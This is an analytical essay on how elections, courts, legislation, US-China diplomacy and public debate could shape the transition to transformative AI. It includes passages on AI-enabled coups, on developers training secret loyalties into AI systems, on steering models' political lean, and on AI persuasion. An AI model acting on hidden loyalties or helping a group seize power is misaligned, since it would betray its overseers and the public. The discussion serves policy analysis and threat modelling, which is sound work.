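### Courts, legislatures and elections

A president who can stop a dangerous AI project can also take it over. Whether he could then keep it depends on courts, legislatures, elections and the willingness of officials to refuse illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could weaken all of these, because a small group would no longer need the cooperation of large numbers of people. They describe three ways this could happen:

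- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them alone.
- Developers could train secret loyalties into AI systems that other people then install in government or the armed forces. The chain of command would look intact until the moment it failed.
- A few people could have sole access to AI with exceptional abilities in strategy, weapons research or hacking, and so outmatch everyone who might resist.

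A head of state could use the first to remove checks on their power, a general could use it in a military coup, and the head of an AI company could use the other two. Proposed remedies include requiring government AI to obey the law rather than any individual, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems so they can check each other. Someone in authority would have to adopt these measures before they are needed, and the people with the most authority may be the least willing to do so.

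The routes face two obstacles. A government would have to hand over much of its work to AI systems before testing them thoroughly, and rival companies a few months behind might have systems that could expose or resist the plot. Both obstacles are smaller if AI improves very fast.

Citizens could also lose influence without anyone plotting to take it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and its owners paid most of the taxes, a government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. Elections might go on as before while officials listened more and more to whoever supplied the revenue. Similarly, states that depend on oil revenue often tax their citizens lightly and take little notice of them.

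Institutions may be able to outlive the dependence on people's labour that helped to create them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and is still one, and retired people receive pensions and vote in large numbers long after employers have stopped needing them. But Norway still needs its workers, and retired people have children who work, so neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone's labour were needed. If institutions did survive that change, their strength at the start of the transition would matter even more.

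People disagree about how strong democratic institutions are now. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which combines ratings from thousands of country experts, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024 in its 2025 report. This was the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies had been in the majority. Bright Line Watch, which surveys American political scientists, found that their average rating of US democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025.

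Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, object that such scores depend on judgement. Reading more about democratic decline might lead experts to mark countries down for things they used to overlook. Little and Meng instead used facts that need less interpretation, such as how often governing parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Knutsen and colleagues, who work with the V-Dem data, replied the same year that such counts miss subtler damage and also involve judgement. They tested whether the experts had become generally more pessimistic and found little evidence of it. The dispute is about the world average, so a particular country could be declining steeply even if Little and Meng are right.

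The 2026 American midterms showed that the opposition could still win heavily. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the new House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Before the vote, Trump warned of mass voting by noncitizens and filed lawsuits in Alaska and California. Afterward, he said he would accept the results, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. This is good evidence about elections, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can restrain a president between elections.

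A change of majority alters what Congress can prevent. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicts that Democrats will stop the steady confirmation of Trump's judges and open investigations on many subjects. They gain much less power to make law, because Trump has promised to be "Mr. Veto". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

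Some of these differences last far longer than others. Investigations end when the party leading them loses its majority, whereas a federal judge appointed at 50 may still be sitting in 2050. Democratic decline can also reverse. Poland's governing party lost the 2023 election after eight years in which the country's V-Dem scores fell sharply. In ordinary times this supports the averaging-out objection. But if a transition had come in the seventh year, voters might have removed the party too late. Even an independent court would matter at that point only if the people or AI systems responsible for carrying out its orders did so.

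### AI laws and voluntary promises

Federal AI policy changed abruptly with the presidency. Within months of revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration had a plan that promoted faster building permits, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI. But the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration founded to test models, still exists after two name changes, though it may not do the same work. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how the institute's mission, staff and independence have changed.

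Some states passed their own laws. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks and incident reports, with a 24-hour reporting deadline if the danger is imminent, and protects whistleblowers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A 2025 Illinois law bars companies from offering therapy by AI. It may do more for people today than the other two, but it is hard to see how it would affect a transition.

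Whether such laws survive depends partly on pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found lawmakers still divided over pre-emption. One compromise is to override only the weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act bill to do this, possibly without its Republican author.

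Federal pre-emption of state laws matters here because it would make safety regulation depend on one law instead of several. Suppose three states each have an independent 50% chance of keeping an effective safety law until the transition. The chance that at least one law survives is then about 88%, compared with 50% for a single federal law with the same odds. A strict law in one large state can affect a company's conduct everywhere, because companies seldom train a separate model for each state. The same reasoning makes a harmful state law harder to get rid of, which is the main complaint of those who want one national rule.

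The midterms' effect on federal law is harder to predict than the size of the swing suggests. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five AI topics. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Taken alone, these ratings suggest that a different majority would act much the same on every topic except data centres.

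But majorities decide which bills get a vote, and their leaders may differ from their average member. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes the party's plans for January as a sharp shift from a Congress that mostly promoted AI and declined to pass restrictions. The bills often have supporters in both parties. The FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits, began with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). With a president ready to veto, bills like this one have a better chance than Bernie Sanders' proposal to ban superintelligence.

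A statute would probably last long enough to matter. On Freitas-Groff's half-life of 50 years, a law passed in 2027 would keep 87% of its effect in 2037, and even a much less durable law would outlast most executive orders. It is less clear whether a statute would do enough during the transition. A published safety framework helps only if somebody reads it and can act on it. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". But the president can dismiss the secretary, so the law's value would depend on who won the last presidential election.

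Voluntary promises are easier to get and easier to abandon. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers company safeguards, external audits and board oversight but created no regulator. Franzen cites a Semafor report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the text. The accord may still help, because auditors can find problems and breaking a public promise is embarrassing. But it is poor evidence that the president's choice mattered, since the companies had so much influence over what they promised.

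### The United States and China

In September, Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

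In November Trump met Xi Jinping again, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

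In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's understanding is broader and vaguer but continues in the same direction, which suggests that both countries have an interest in such promises whoever governs. Presidents might differ more in what they would refuse. Trump has said that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Herd thinks a negotiated slowdown by both countries is quite plausible, citing a speech this year in which Xi called for measures to prevent a loss of control, and a president who wanted such a deal would at least try for one.

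Chip exports show that a real policy change can have a small effect. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China. None had shipped by then, according to Lau and colleagues, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments. Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders. A voter who supported or opposed Trump because of chip exports would have been right to expect a policy change, but would probably have overestimated how many chips would reach China as a result.

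An unwritten understanding can lapse whenever either leader finds it inconvenient, and neither leader can bind his successor. Washington can also tighten export rules overnight, as it did on 16 November, but it can't recall chips already delivered. Those chips would stay useful for several years before becoming obsolete, so they would affect the transition most if it came soon.

If transformative AI did come soon, this channel could matter more than the other three. A small technological lead might grow into hegemony, and fear of that could tempt the country behind to attack or sabotage the leader. If a government lost control of an AI system, an agreed way to report accidents would help it convince a rival that it had not launched an attack. Such reporting would do less to settle who ends up ahead, which would require an agreement that both powers could verify. A promise to keep humans involved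 is difficult to verify because an officer who approves whatever a machine recommends is still involved.

### Companies, events and the dangers of a stronger state

In each channel, the choice between candidates had less influence than campaigners might expect. A sceptic can go further and argue that companies, not governments, make the most important decisions, because they choose what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Companies can act within days, while a bill may take years. Voters did not choose the people who signed the September accord on the companies' behalf and cannot remove them.

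Yet the government can reward, supply, sue and threaten these companies, and they can hardly leave. An unsympathetic president could do much to undo a company's safety policy, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests. Politicians have allowed companies the freedom to decide, and could withdraw it. The sceptic's point is strongest if the transition comes very early, because a government with few technical staff might not understand what the companies had built until it was already in use.

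Events may also push any government towards tighter control of AI. The Trump administration began by removing restrictions, but in 2026 it asked for early access to new models and signed an accord on auditing them. Washington tightened chip rules less than three weeks after *The New York Times* published a story about Chinese intelligence and Nvidia's chief executive. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes officials who are considering limiting open-source models and moving control of AI policy from technology entrepreneurs towards intelligence agencies. He says these moves are neither Machiavellian nor malicious. If he is right, security fears would push a president of either party in this direction.

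Events can push a government to act, but they rarely determine what it does. A frightened government could demand safety tests, reserve the best models for its own agencies, or seek a treaty, and these lead to very different futures. Preparation also matters, because officials in a crisis tend to use whatever plan is already written. The argument from events is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that the government will act only under a particular president than to the claim that the choice of president affects which action it takes.

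The remaining objection is that successful political work on AI could make things worse by giving the state more power. Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* (2026) raises it briefly. Its author trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government under any administration, but he predicts, without offering evidence, that a government with no say would "lunge" and take over everything. He therefore wants lasting but limited interference, enough to be of some use for safety and to give officials a feeling of control. The government might seize the industry if it has too little oversight, but too much oversight might itself amount to a seizure.

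Forethought's distinction between takeover impact and trajectory impact gives a rough way to weigh this. Suppose again that the chance of avoiding AI takeover is 0.8 and the value of the future if takeover is avoided is 0.3, for an expected value of 0.24. If a law letting the president halt any AI project raised the chance to 0.82, but the danger of abuse lowered the value to 0.29, the expected value would fall to about 0.238. On these invented numbers, the law would do slightly more harm than good even though it makes takeover less likely.

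The same law could do better with limits, such as having a halt expire after 30 days unless a court or Congress extended it, or applying the halt to the government's own systems as well as everyone else's. Without the second condition, a president could shut down every rival's AI and keep the government's running. This is a reason to judge bills such as the FRONTIER Act and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act by who can overrule the official in charge. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order shutdowns. Herd's reply to fears about concentrated power is that governments will notice AI's potential anyway, which makes it more important to elect someone trustworthy. But a trustworthy president's successors would inherit the same powers, and they might not be trustworthy.

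### The 2028 presidential term

The winner of the 2028 US presidential election will govern from January 2029 to January 2033. How much of the transition's outcome could depend on who wins?

An election's effect on AI policy depends first on whether the rival would have acted differently. The similar party averages in Newsweek's scorecard and the repeated use of the Defense Production Act suggest that a change of party alone might matter little. But individual presidents can differ much more than party averages, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. As an illustration, we can assume a 40% chance that the two candidates would make importantly different choices about AI.

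The difference would last through the term, because a president's control of the executive branch doesn't fade, so all of the decisions made in that term count. Greenblatt puts 25% of the importance in 2029–2032 and 20% in 2033–2036. If the party that wins in 2028 again has a 75% chance of keeping office, it has a 50-point advantage in the second period, so half of that 20% counts too. The total is 35%, leaving aside at most another 10% from later terms. This generously assumes that a successor from the same party would continue the policy.

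The last question is whether the president's choice would decide anything, given that companies, foreign governments, accidents or AI systems might decide it instead. Put that at 25%. Multiplying the three gives 3.5%. The same calculation for a sceptic and an enthusiast shows where they disagree:

| | Sceptic | Middle | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival would act differently | 10% | 40% | 70% |
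| Share of importance while the difference lasts | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Chance that the president's choice decides the outcome | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of the outcome that depends on the election | 0.35% | 3.5% | 12% |

The sceptic and the enthusiast agree completely about when transformative AI will arrive, yet their answers differ by a factor of 35. More accurate forecasts would therefore not settle their argument. The two would learn more from studying how governments have treated other dangerous technologies, and how far a change of leader altered what those governments did.

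An election matters less if much of the transition is over before the winner takes office. Greenblatt's weights put 15% of the transition's importance before 2029. If that share were 50%, and the later shares shrank in proportion, the 35% would fall to about 21% and the middle estimate to 2.1%. Trump and the Congress elected in November 2026 would then preside over as much of that importance as all their successors combined. For someone who takes the AI Futures Project's forecast seriously, the most important American election of the transition may already have happened.

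These figures cover only the candidates' AI policies and leave out the chance that a president uses AI to stay in power. Suppose that one candidate had a 3% chance of doing so and the other a 1% chance. The difference of two percentage points would be in the same range as the middle estimate, and the resulting dictatorship might never end. A voter could not see this difference by comparing AI policies and would have to look at how each candidate had treated courts, election results and officials who refused an order.

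## How public knowledge and debate could shape the transition

A president can respond to a danger from AI only if somebody notices it, reports it and convinces others. That requires all three parts of good epistemic conditions: finding out what is true, saying it without undue penalty, and correcting collective mistakes. A society can have one without the others. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed an illness that resembled SARS, and one of them, Li Wenliang, warned his colleagues. Within days, the police made him sign a statement saying he had spread false information. The government changed course and locked the city down on 23 January 2020, but by then the virus had spread well beyond Wuhan.

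People disagree about which penalties for speech are undue. Harsh criticism is a normal response to a controversial claim, but losing a job, a licence or one's liberty for making an honest claim is usually excessive. Nearly everyone accepts some penalties, such as those for publishing instructions for a bioweapon.

People may agree only because dissent is dangerous, so agreement doesn't show that conditions for public knowledge and debate are good. A victory for one's own side doesn't show that debate is healthy either. Trust helps only when the trusted source is reliable, and a public that believes a lying government would be better off trusting it less. A useful test of a rule about speech or funding is whether we would accept it if our opponents enforced it.

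### Three routes to the far future

Public knowledge and debate could shape the transition most directly through warnings about AI. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, list reasons why governments fall behind new technology. Developers know more than regulators and pay better salaries, interest groups lobby against change, and harms are hard to foresee while they are still easy to prevent.

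People inside the companies can narrow this gap by speaking up. Suppose ten engineers know of a serious fault in a model, and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 89%. If fear of lawsuits or blacklisting lowers each engineer's chance to 5%, the overall chance drops to 40%. To help in this way, whistleblower protections and experts' credibility need to last only until the warning comes, perhaps a few years. The effect could still be permanent if the warning prevented an AI takeover.

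Public knowledge and debate could also shape the transition by influencing the values and taboos that developers build into AI systems. Companies train models on human writing and publish documents that describe how the models should behave. Dai argues that developers also build in assumptions about what values are, often without noticing. An AI that only follows human values might never look for objective moral truths if they exist, while an AI that searches for them could be disastrous if they don't. If developers assume that people can't be wrong about their own values, they have no reason to build AI that helps people notice moral errors.

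Taboos could have a similar effect. A Forethought podcast discusses the danger that people will reject AI systems' moral reasoning whenever its conclusions seem "weird", and so lock in something mediocre. A panel of respectable Europeans in 1700 would probably have rejected votes for women on these grounds. But a present-day taboo would matter in the long run only if it survived every retraining until some version of the AI became very hard to replace. Developers release new models every few months, so they have many chances to drop it.

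The third route concerns whether people can still revise their moral views after the transition. It requires much more persistence than the other two, because freedom to dissent would have to survive the transition and then last indefinitely, even if people could design successors who never wanted to dissent. Current opinions would not have to survive. Dai expects less variety of values in an economy run by AI, because copies of one system with shared goals would waste less effort on conflicts of interest. He accepts that nobody can be confident about this in advance.

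### Whether the parties hear the same warnings

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that in 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026, this had risen to 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. The survey covered 3,488 adults, according to the research firm SSRS (2026). Most of the change since 2023 was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties have hardly changed.

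Many voters may be taking their cue from a Republican president who promotes AI, although the survey can't establish this. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar switch in doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI. If people judge AI by who is in power, the next change of president could reverse the pattern again, and present opinion would be a poor guide to who will believe a warning in 2031.

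Democrats and Republicans agree more about the government's duties on AI than about the pace of AI development. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said that AI is developing too fast. But about eight in ten adults, including most members of both parties, called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI.

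Some of this agreement depends on which question is asked. The same programme found large majorities of both parties in favour of treaties to regulate large-scale AI. But *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, found that six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. Republicans may like a particular treaty and still dislike international coordination in general. A campaign against a real treaty would presumably appeal to that general dislike.

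### Threats to debate, as seen from left and right

Conservatives and some liberals worry about enforced orthodoxy in universities and professions. Many American universities asked job applicants to describe their commitment to diversity, which critics saw as a test of political belief. MIT dropped the requirement in 2024. California passed a law in 2022 that let regulators discipline doctors for giving patients COVID misinformation, and repealed it a year later. Defenders reply that a university may ask whether a teacher can work with all its students, and that medical boards exist to stop bad advice. But if researchers expect to lose their careers for reaching the wrong conclusion, they will avoid the subject, and errors in the orthodox view will be harder to find. Dai's fear of another cultural revolution was an extreme version of this worry.

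Liberals worry more about government pressure on science and the media. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard after the university refused its demands about hiring and admissions. The administration said it was fighting antisemitism, but in September a federal judge ruled the freeze illegal. Conservatives have a similar complaint about Biden's officials, who pressed social media companies to remove posts about COVID. The Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over this in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never decided whether the pressure was lawful.

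Partisan misinformation weakens a society's ability to correct itself. Many Republicans still believed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election even after courts rejected dozens of lawsuits making that claim. But attempts to suppress misinformation can go wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the COVID virus was man-made. It stopped in May, after prominent scientists called for a proper investigation of whether the virus had come from a laboratory.

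AI systems tuned to please a government or an owner create a newer danger. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) describes the order as his most robust regulation of AI up to then. Private owners can interfere too. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions.

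Trump's order addresses a reasonable complaint if most models are biased towards the left. It also lets officials decide what counts as neutral, and his successors could use that power against conservatives.

### Political bias in AI systems

Most studies find that models lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-playing scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its answers varied too much for this score to be statistically distinguishable from zero. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews earlier work with similar results, including a study of 43 models in which 76% preferred the Democrats in the 2024 presidential race. It criticises this research for relying on questionnaires designed for people instead of the tasks people use AI for.

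The size of the lean is much less certain. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave eight models a well-known political questionnaire in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, instructions and answer format changed the scores considerably. Results for particular models also differ between studies. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) cites research that found Google's Gemini more centrist than other models, but *PoliticsBench* scored it at 28, close to OpenAI's GPT at 29.

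Even an accurate score would not show why a model leans left. The cause could be its training text, its developer's choices, or questions on which the evidence favours one side. Whoever designed the test also chose the scale's midpoint, and American centrists would look right-wing in some countries.

Anyone with access to a model's internal workings may be able to change its political lean. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) analysed 190,491 tweets by American politicians and found a single direction in a model's internal activity that separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Two randomly chosen tweets, one from each party, fell in the expected order along this direction about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing the activity along this direction while the model was writing shifted its output systematically. The lean of today's models may therefore not last, and it probably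 matters less than who is allowed to adjust a model and whether outsiders can detect the adjustment.

Bias in the training text is harder to remove. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state-controlled media and found that such material makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of a persecuted minority in China. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how censorship distorts the record in Russian. Because Russia restricts what it calls LGBT propaganda, mostly one viewpoint remains online, and a model trained on that text could present it as public consensus. The TildeOpen developers filtered their Russian data to compensate. Even if a later government repealed the restrictions, the training data would still lack the arguments that people had been too afraid to write.

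### AI as a persuader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports four preregistered experiments on whether AI can out-argue skilled people. They involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

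The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group. Ordinary participants moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters chose the topics and competed for £1,000 prizes. Letting debaters practise against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims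 had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. If the AI's effect shrank by the same proportion each month over the typical delay of ten months, its half-life was about 3.6 months, and only 1% would remain after two years. The real decline was probably fast at first and slower later.

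A conversation in 2026 is therefore unlikely to influence a decision in 2031, though one held the week before a vote could. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this over long periods. The participants were also paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a political campaign that much attention.

AI persuasion could favour whoever can afford the best models. Even if everyone had equal access, developers could still decide which positions their models argue for. But AI persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich opponents. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

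### Recovery from repression

Societies have often recovered from repression and propaganda. The Soviet Union effectively banned genetics in 1948 in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theories, and rehabilitated it in the mid-1960s. China suspended competitive university entrance exams during the Cultural Revolution and restored them in 1977. The Hollywood blacklist of suspected communists had largely broken down by 1960. Persuasion also faded rapidly in Hackenburg's experiments, so a sceptic can reasonably expect later generations to undo most of the damage from today's conflicts.

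These recoveries took time and outside help. Soviet biologists needed more than 15 years, longer than the decade in which transformative AI might arrive. They could then learn from foreign scientists who had never stopped studying genetics, and from older colleagues who remembered it. It also helped that Lysenko lost his influence after Nikita Khrushchev fell from power. North Korea, where one family has ruled since 1948, has had no such recovery. The historical record is good evidence that free societies usually correct their mistakes eventually, but weaker evidence that they would do so before a transition.

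### Whether AI would overwhelm inherited habits

Although AI might change debate so much that today's habits no longer matter, even if they last until the transition, a large effect from AI doesn't by itself make earlier work worthless. Suppose we could score epistemic conditions out of 100, and that political effort now would raise the score at the transition from 50 to 55. If AI then lowers every score by 30, the score is 20 without the effort and 25 with it, which is still a difference of five points.

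The earlier work is wasted if AI replaces existing habits completely, leaving both societies with the same score, or if what matters is a threshold that neither reaches. If heeding a warning requires a score of 40, then 25 is no better than 20. But if AI lowered the scores by 12 instead, to 38 and 43, the extra five points would put one society above the threshold. The objection is strongest if AI's effects are either overwhelming or the same everywhere. Political choices could make those effects differ between societies, for example by letting independent researchers test models for hidden loyalties.

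AI might also improve collective reasoning. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that better translation could help countries find common ground and that AI could help design incentives to share information truthfully. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which talking to a chatbot taught people about politics as effectively as searching the internet. They also cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which it talked people into them.

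Fact-checking is perhaps the most promising use. The AI systems in Hackenburg's experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far more than most listeners could verify. But the researchers extracted the claims and checked them against web sources automatically, and a voter's own AI could do the same during a conversation. This would help only if voters chose an accurate checker over a flattering one. AI could also summarise thousands of research papers for a legislator or let officials rehearse an AI emergency cheaply. Free societies would probably benefit more from such tools, because their officials can act on unwelcome answers without fear of punishment.

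### Dai on status and philosophical competence

Dai's recent writing gives a reason to doubt that these tools would be enough. A model can compare a claim about unemployment with published statistics, but there is no agreed way to check a claim about what makes a life worth living. On Forethought's podcast, Dai said that AI's philosophical and strategic competence is likely, by default, to lag dangerously behind its abilities in coding and science, because developers train AI on tasks with plenty of data and quick feedback, which philosophy lacks.

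AI could generate arguments and replies much faster than people can. Dai grants that this may help, but philosophers who have read the same literature already reach opposite conclusions. He expects that people would be tempted to let AI make the final judgement if they had far more to read and urgent decisions to make. He also knows of only one professional philosopher, Amanda Askell, who works closely with researchers on AI alignment. He compares doing alignment research with so few philosophers to building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists.

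Status games make the problem harder. Dai believes that people adopt moral views largely to gain the esteem of others, and that they avoid discussing this because admitting it would lower their standing. He would like moral change to depend more on careful reasoning, but he doesn't want people to stop caring about status, because that concern also keeps them honest and cooperative. Intellectuals have often been the keenest supporters of disastrous ideologies, which is a reason to doubt that more philosophy would be safer. Dai replies that most of what people call philosophy has not been careful.

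*Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what good philosophical reasoning is and how to recognise it. Dai thinks this may take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields, so he wants a long pause in AI development. One commenter replies that a pause of that length isn't achievable. Another argues that theoretical computer science finally makes such problems tractable, which would shorten the wait.

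If Dai is right about the timescale, better public debate before 2030 would not settle the hard questions in time. But it could help people recognise that the questions are still open, and so make them more willing to slow AI development or avoid irreversible decisions.

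## Whether the better side can be identified in advance

Anyone who hopes to influence the AI transition through an election has to choose a side before seeing how it would govern. A wrong choice could do as much harm as a right one could do good. Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone has no adequate grounds to say whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

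In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers someone who helps an old lady across the road, delaying both of them and everyone they pass by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is born, who does different things all their life and has different descendants. These effects don't fade with time or cancel out. As in the coin-toss example, the average effect shrinks towards zero as the number of effects grows, but the total tends to move further from zero. If 10,000 effects each add or subtract one unit at random, the total has a standard deviation of 100 units. We can therefore never be much more than 50% sure that helping will turn out for the best.

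Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it should not trouble us. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two cancel out when we estimate expected value, which leaves the benefit we can foresee.

The philosopher James Lenman objects that the argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. For example, if we know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten colours. Greaves replies that we should restrict the principle rather than abandon it, because medical statistics depends on something like it. *The Cluelessness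 Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think one option's long-run effects would be systematically better, other reasons to think the same of its rival, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves' example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save but not the effects on population size, which could matter more and might be good or bad. The arguments that the world has too many people aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so they don't cancel out as the stories about the old lady do. The lack of a decisive argument also doesn't oblige us to put the odds at exactly even.

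An election involves both kinds of case. Going to the polls lengthens a queue and changes who meets whom, but a voter can safely ignore those effects. The candidates' policies are a complex case, which is how Greaves describes government decisions about war or taxes. A president who restricts AI companies might prevent an AI takeover, let China take the lead, or get the public used to state control of a dangerous technology. These possibilities differ in kind, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

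### What a probability above one half is worth

Let S be the stakes, meaning how much better the future would be under the better winner than under the worse one. If the side we favour is better with probability q, helping it to win gains S with probability q and loses S with probability 1 − q. The expected gain is

qS − (1 − q)S = (2q − 1)S

The expected gain is 20% of the stakes at q = 0.6 and 2% at q = 0.51. A voter at 0.51 would therefore need stakes ten times as high to have the same expected gain as a voter at 0.6. A voter at exactly 0.5 gains nothing, however high the stakes. The middle estimate for the 2028 presidential election was that 3.5% of the transition's outcome depends on who wins. Even a campaigner who was certain to change the result would have an expected gain of only 0.7% of the transition's outcome at q = 0.6 and 0.07% at q = 0.51.

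The gain from choosing well, G, may differ from the loss from choosing badly, L. Taking part then has positive expected value only if q, the probability of choosing well, exceeds L / (G + L). Someone who thinks the favoured candidate could do twice as much harm as good needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the choice is right.

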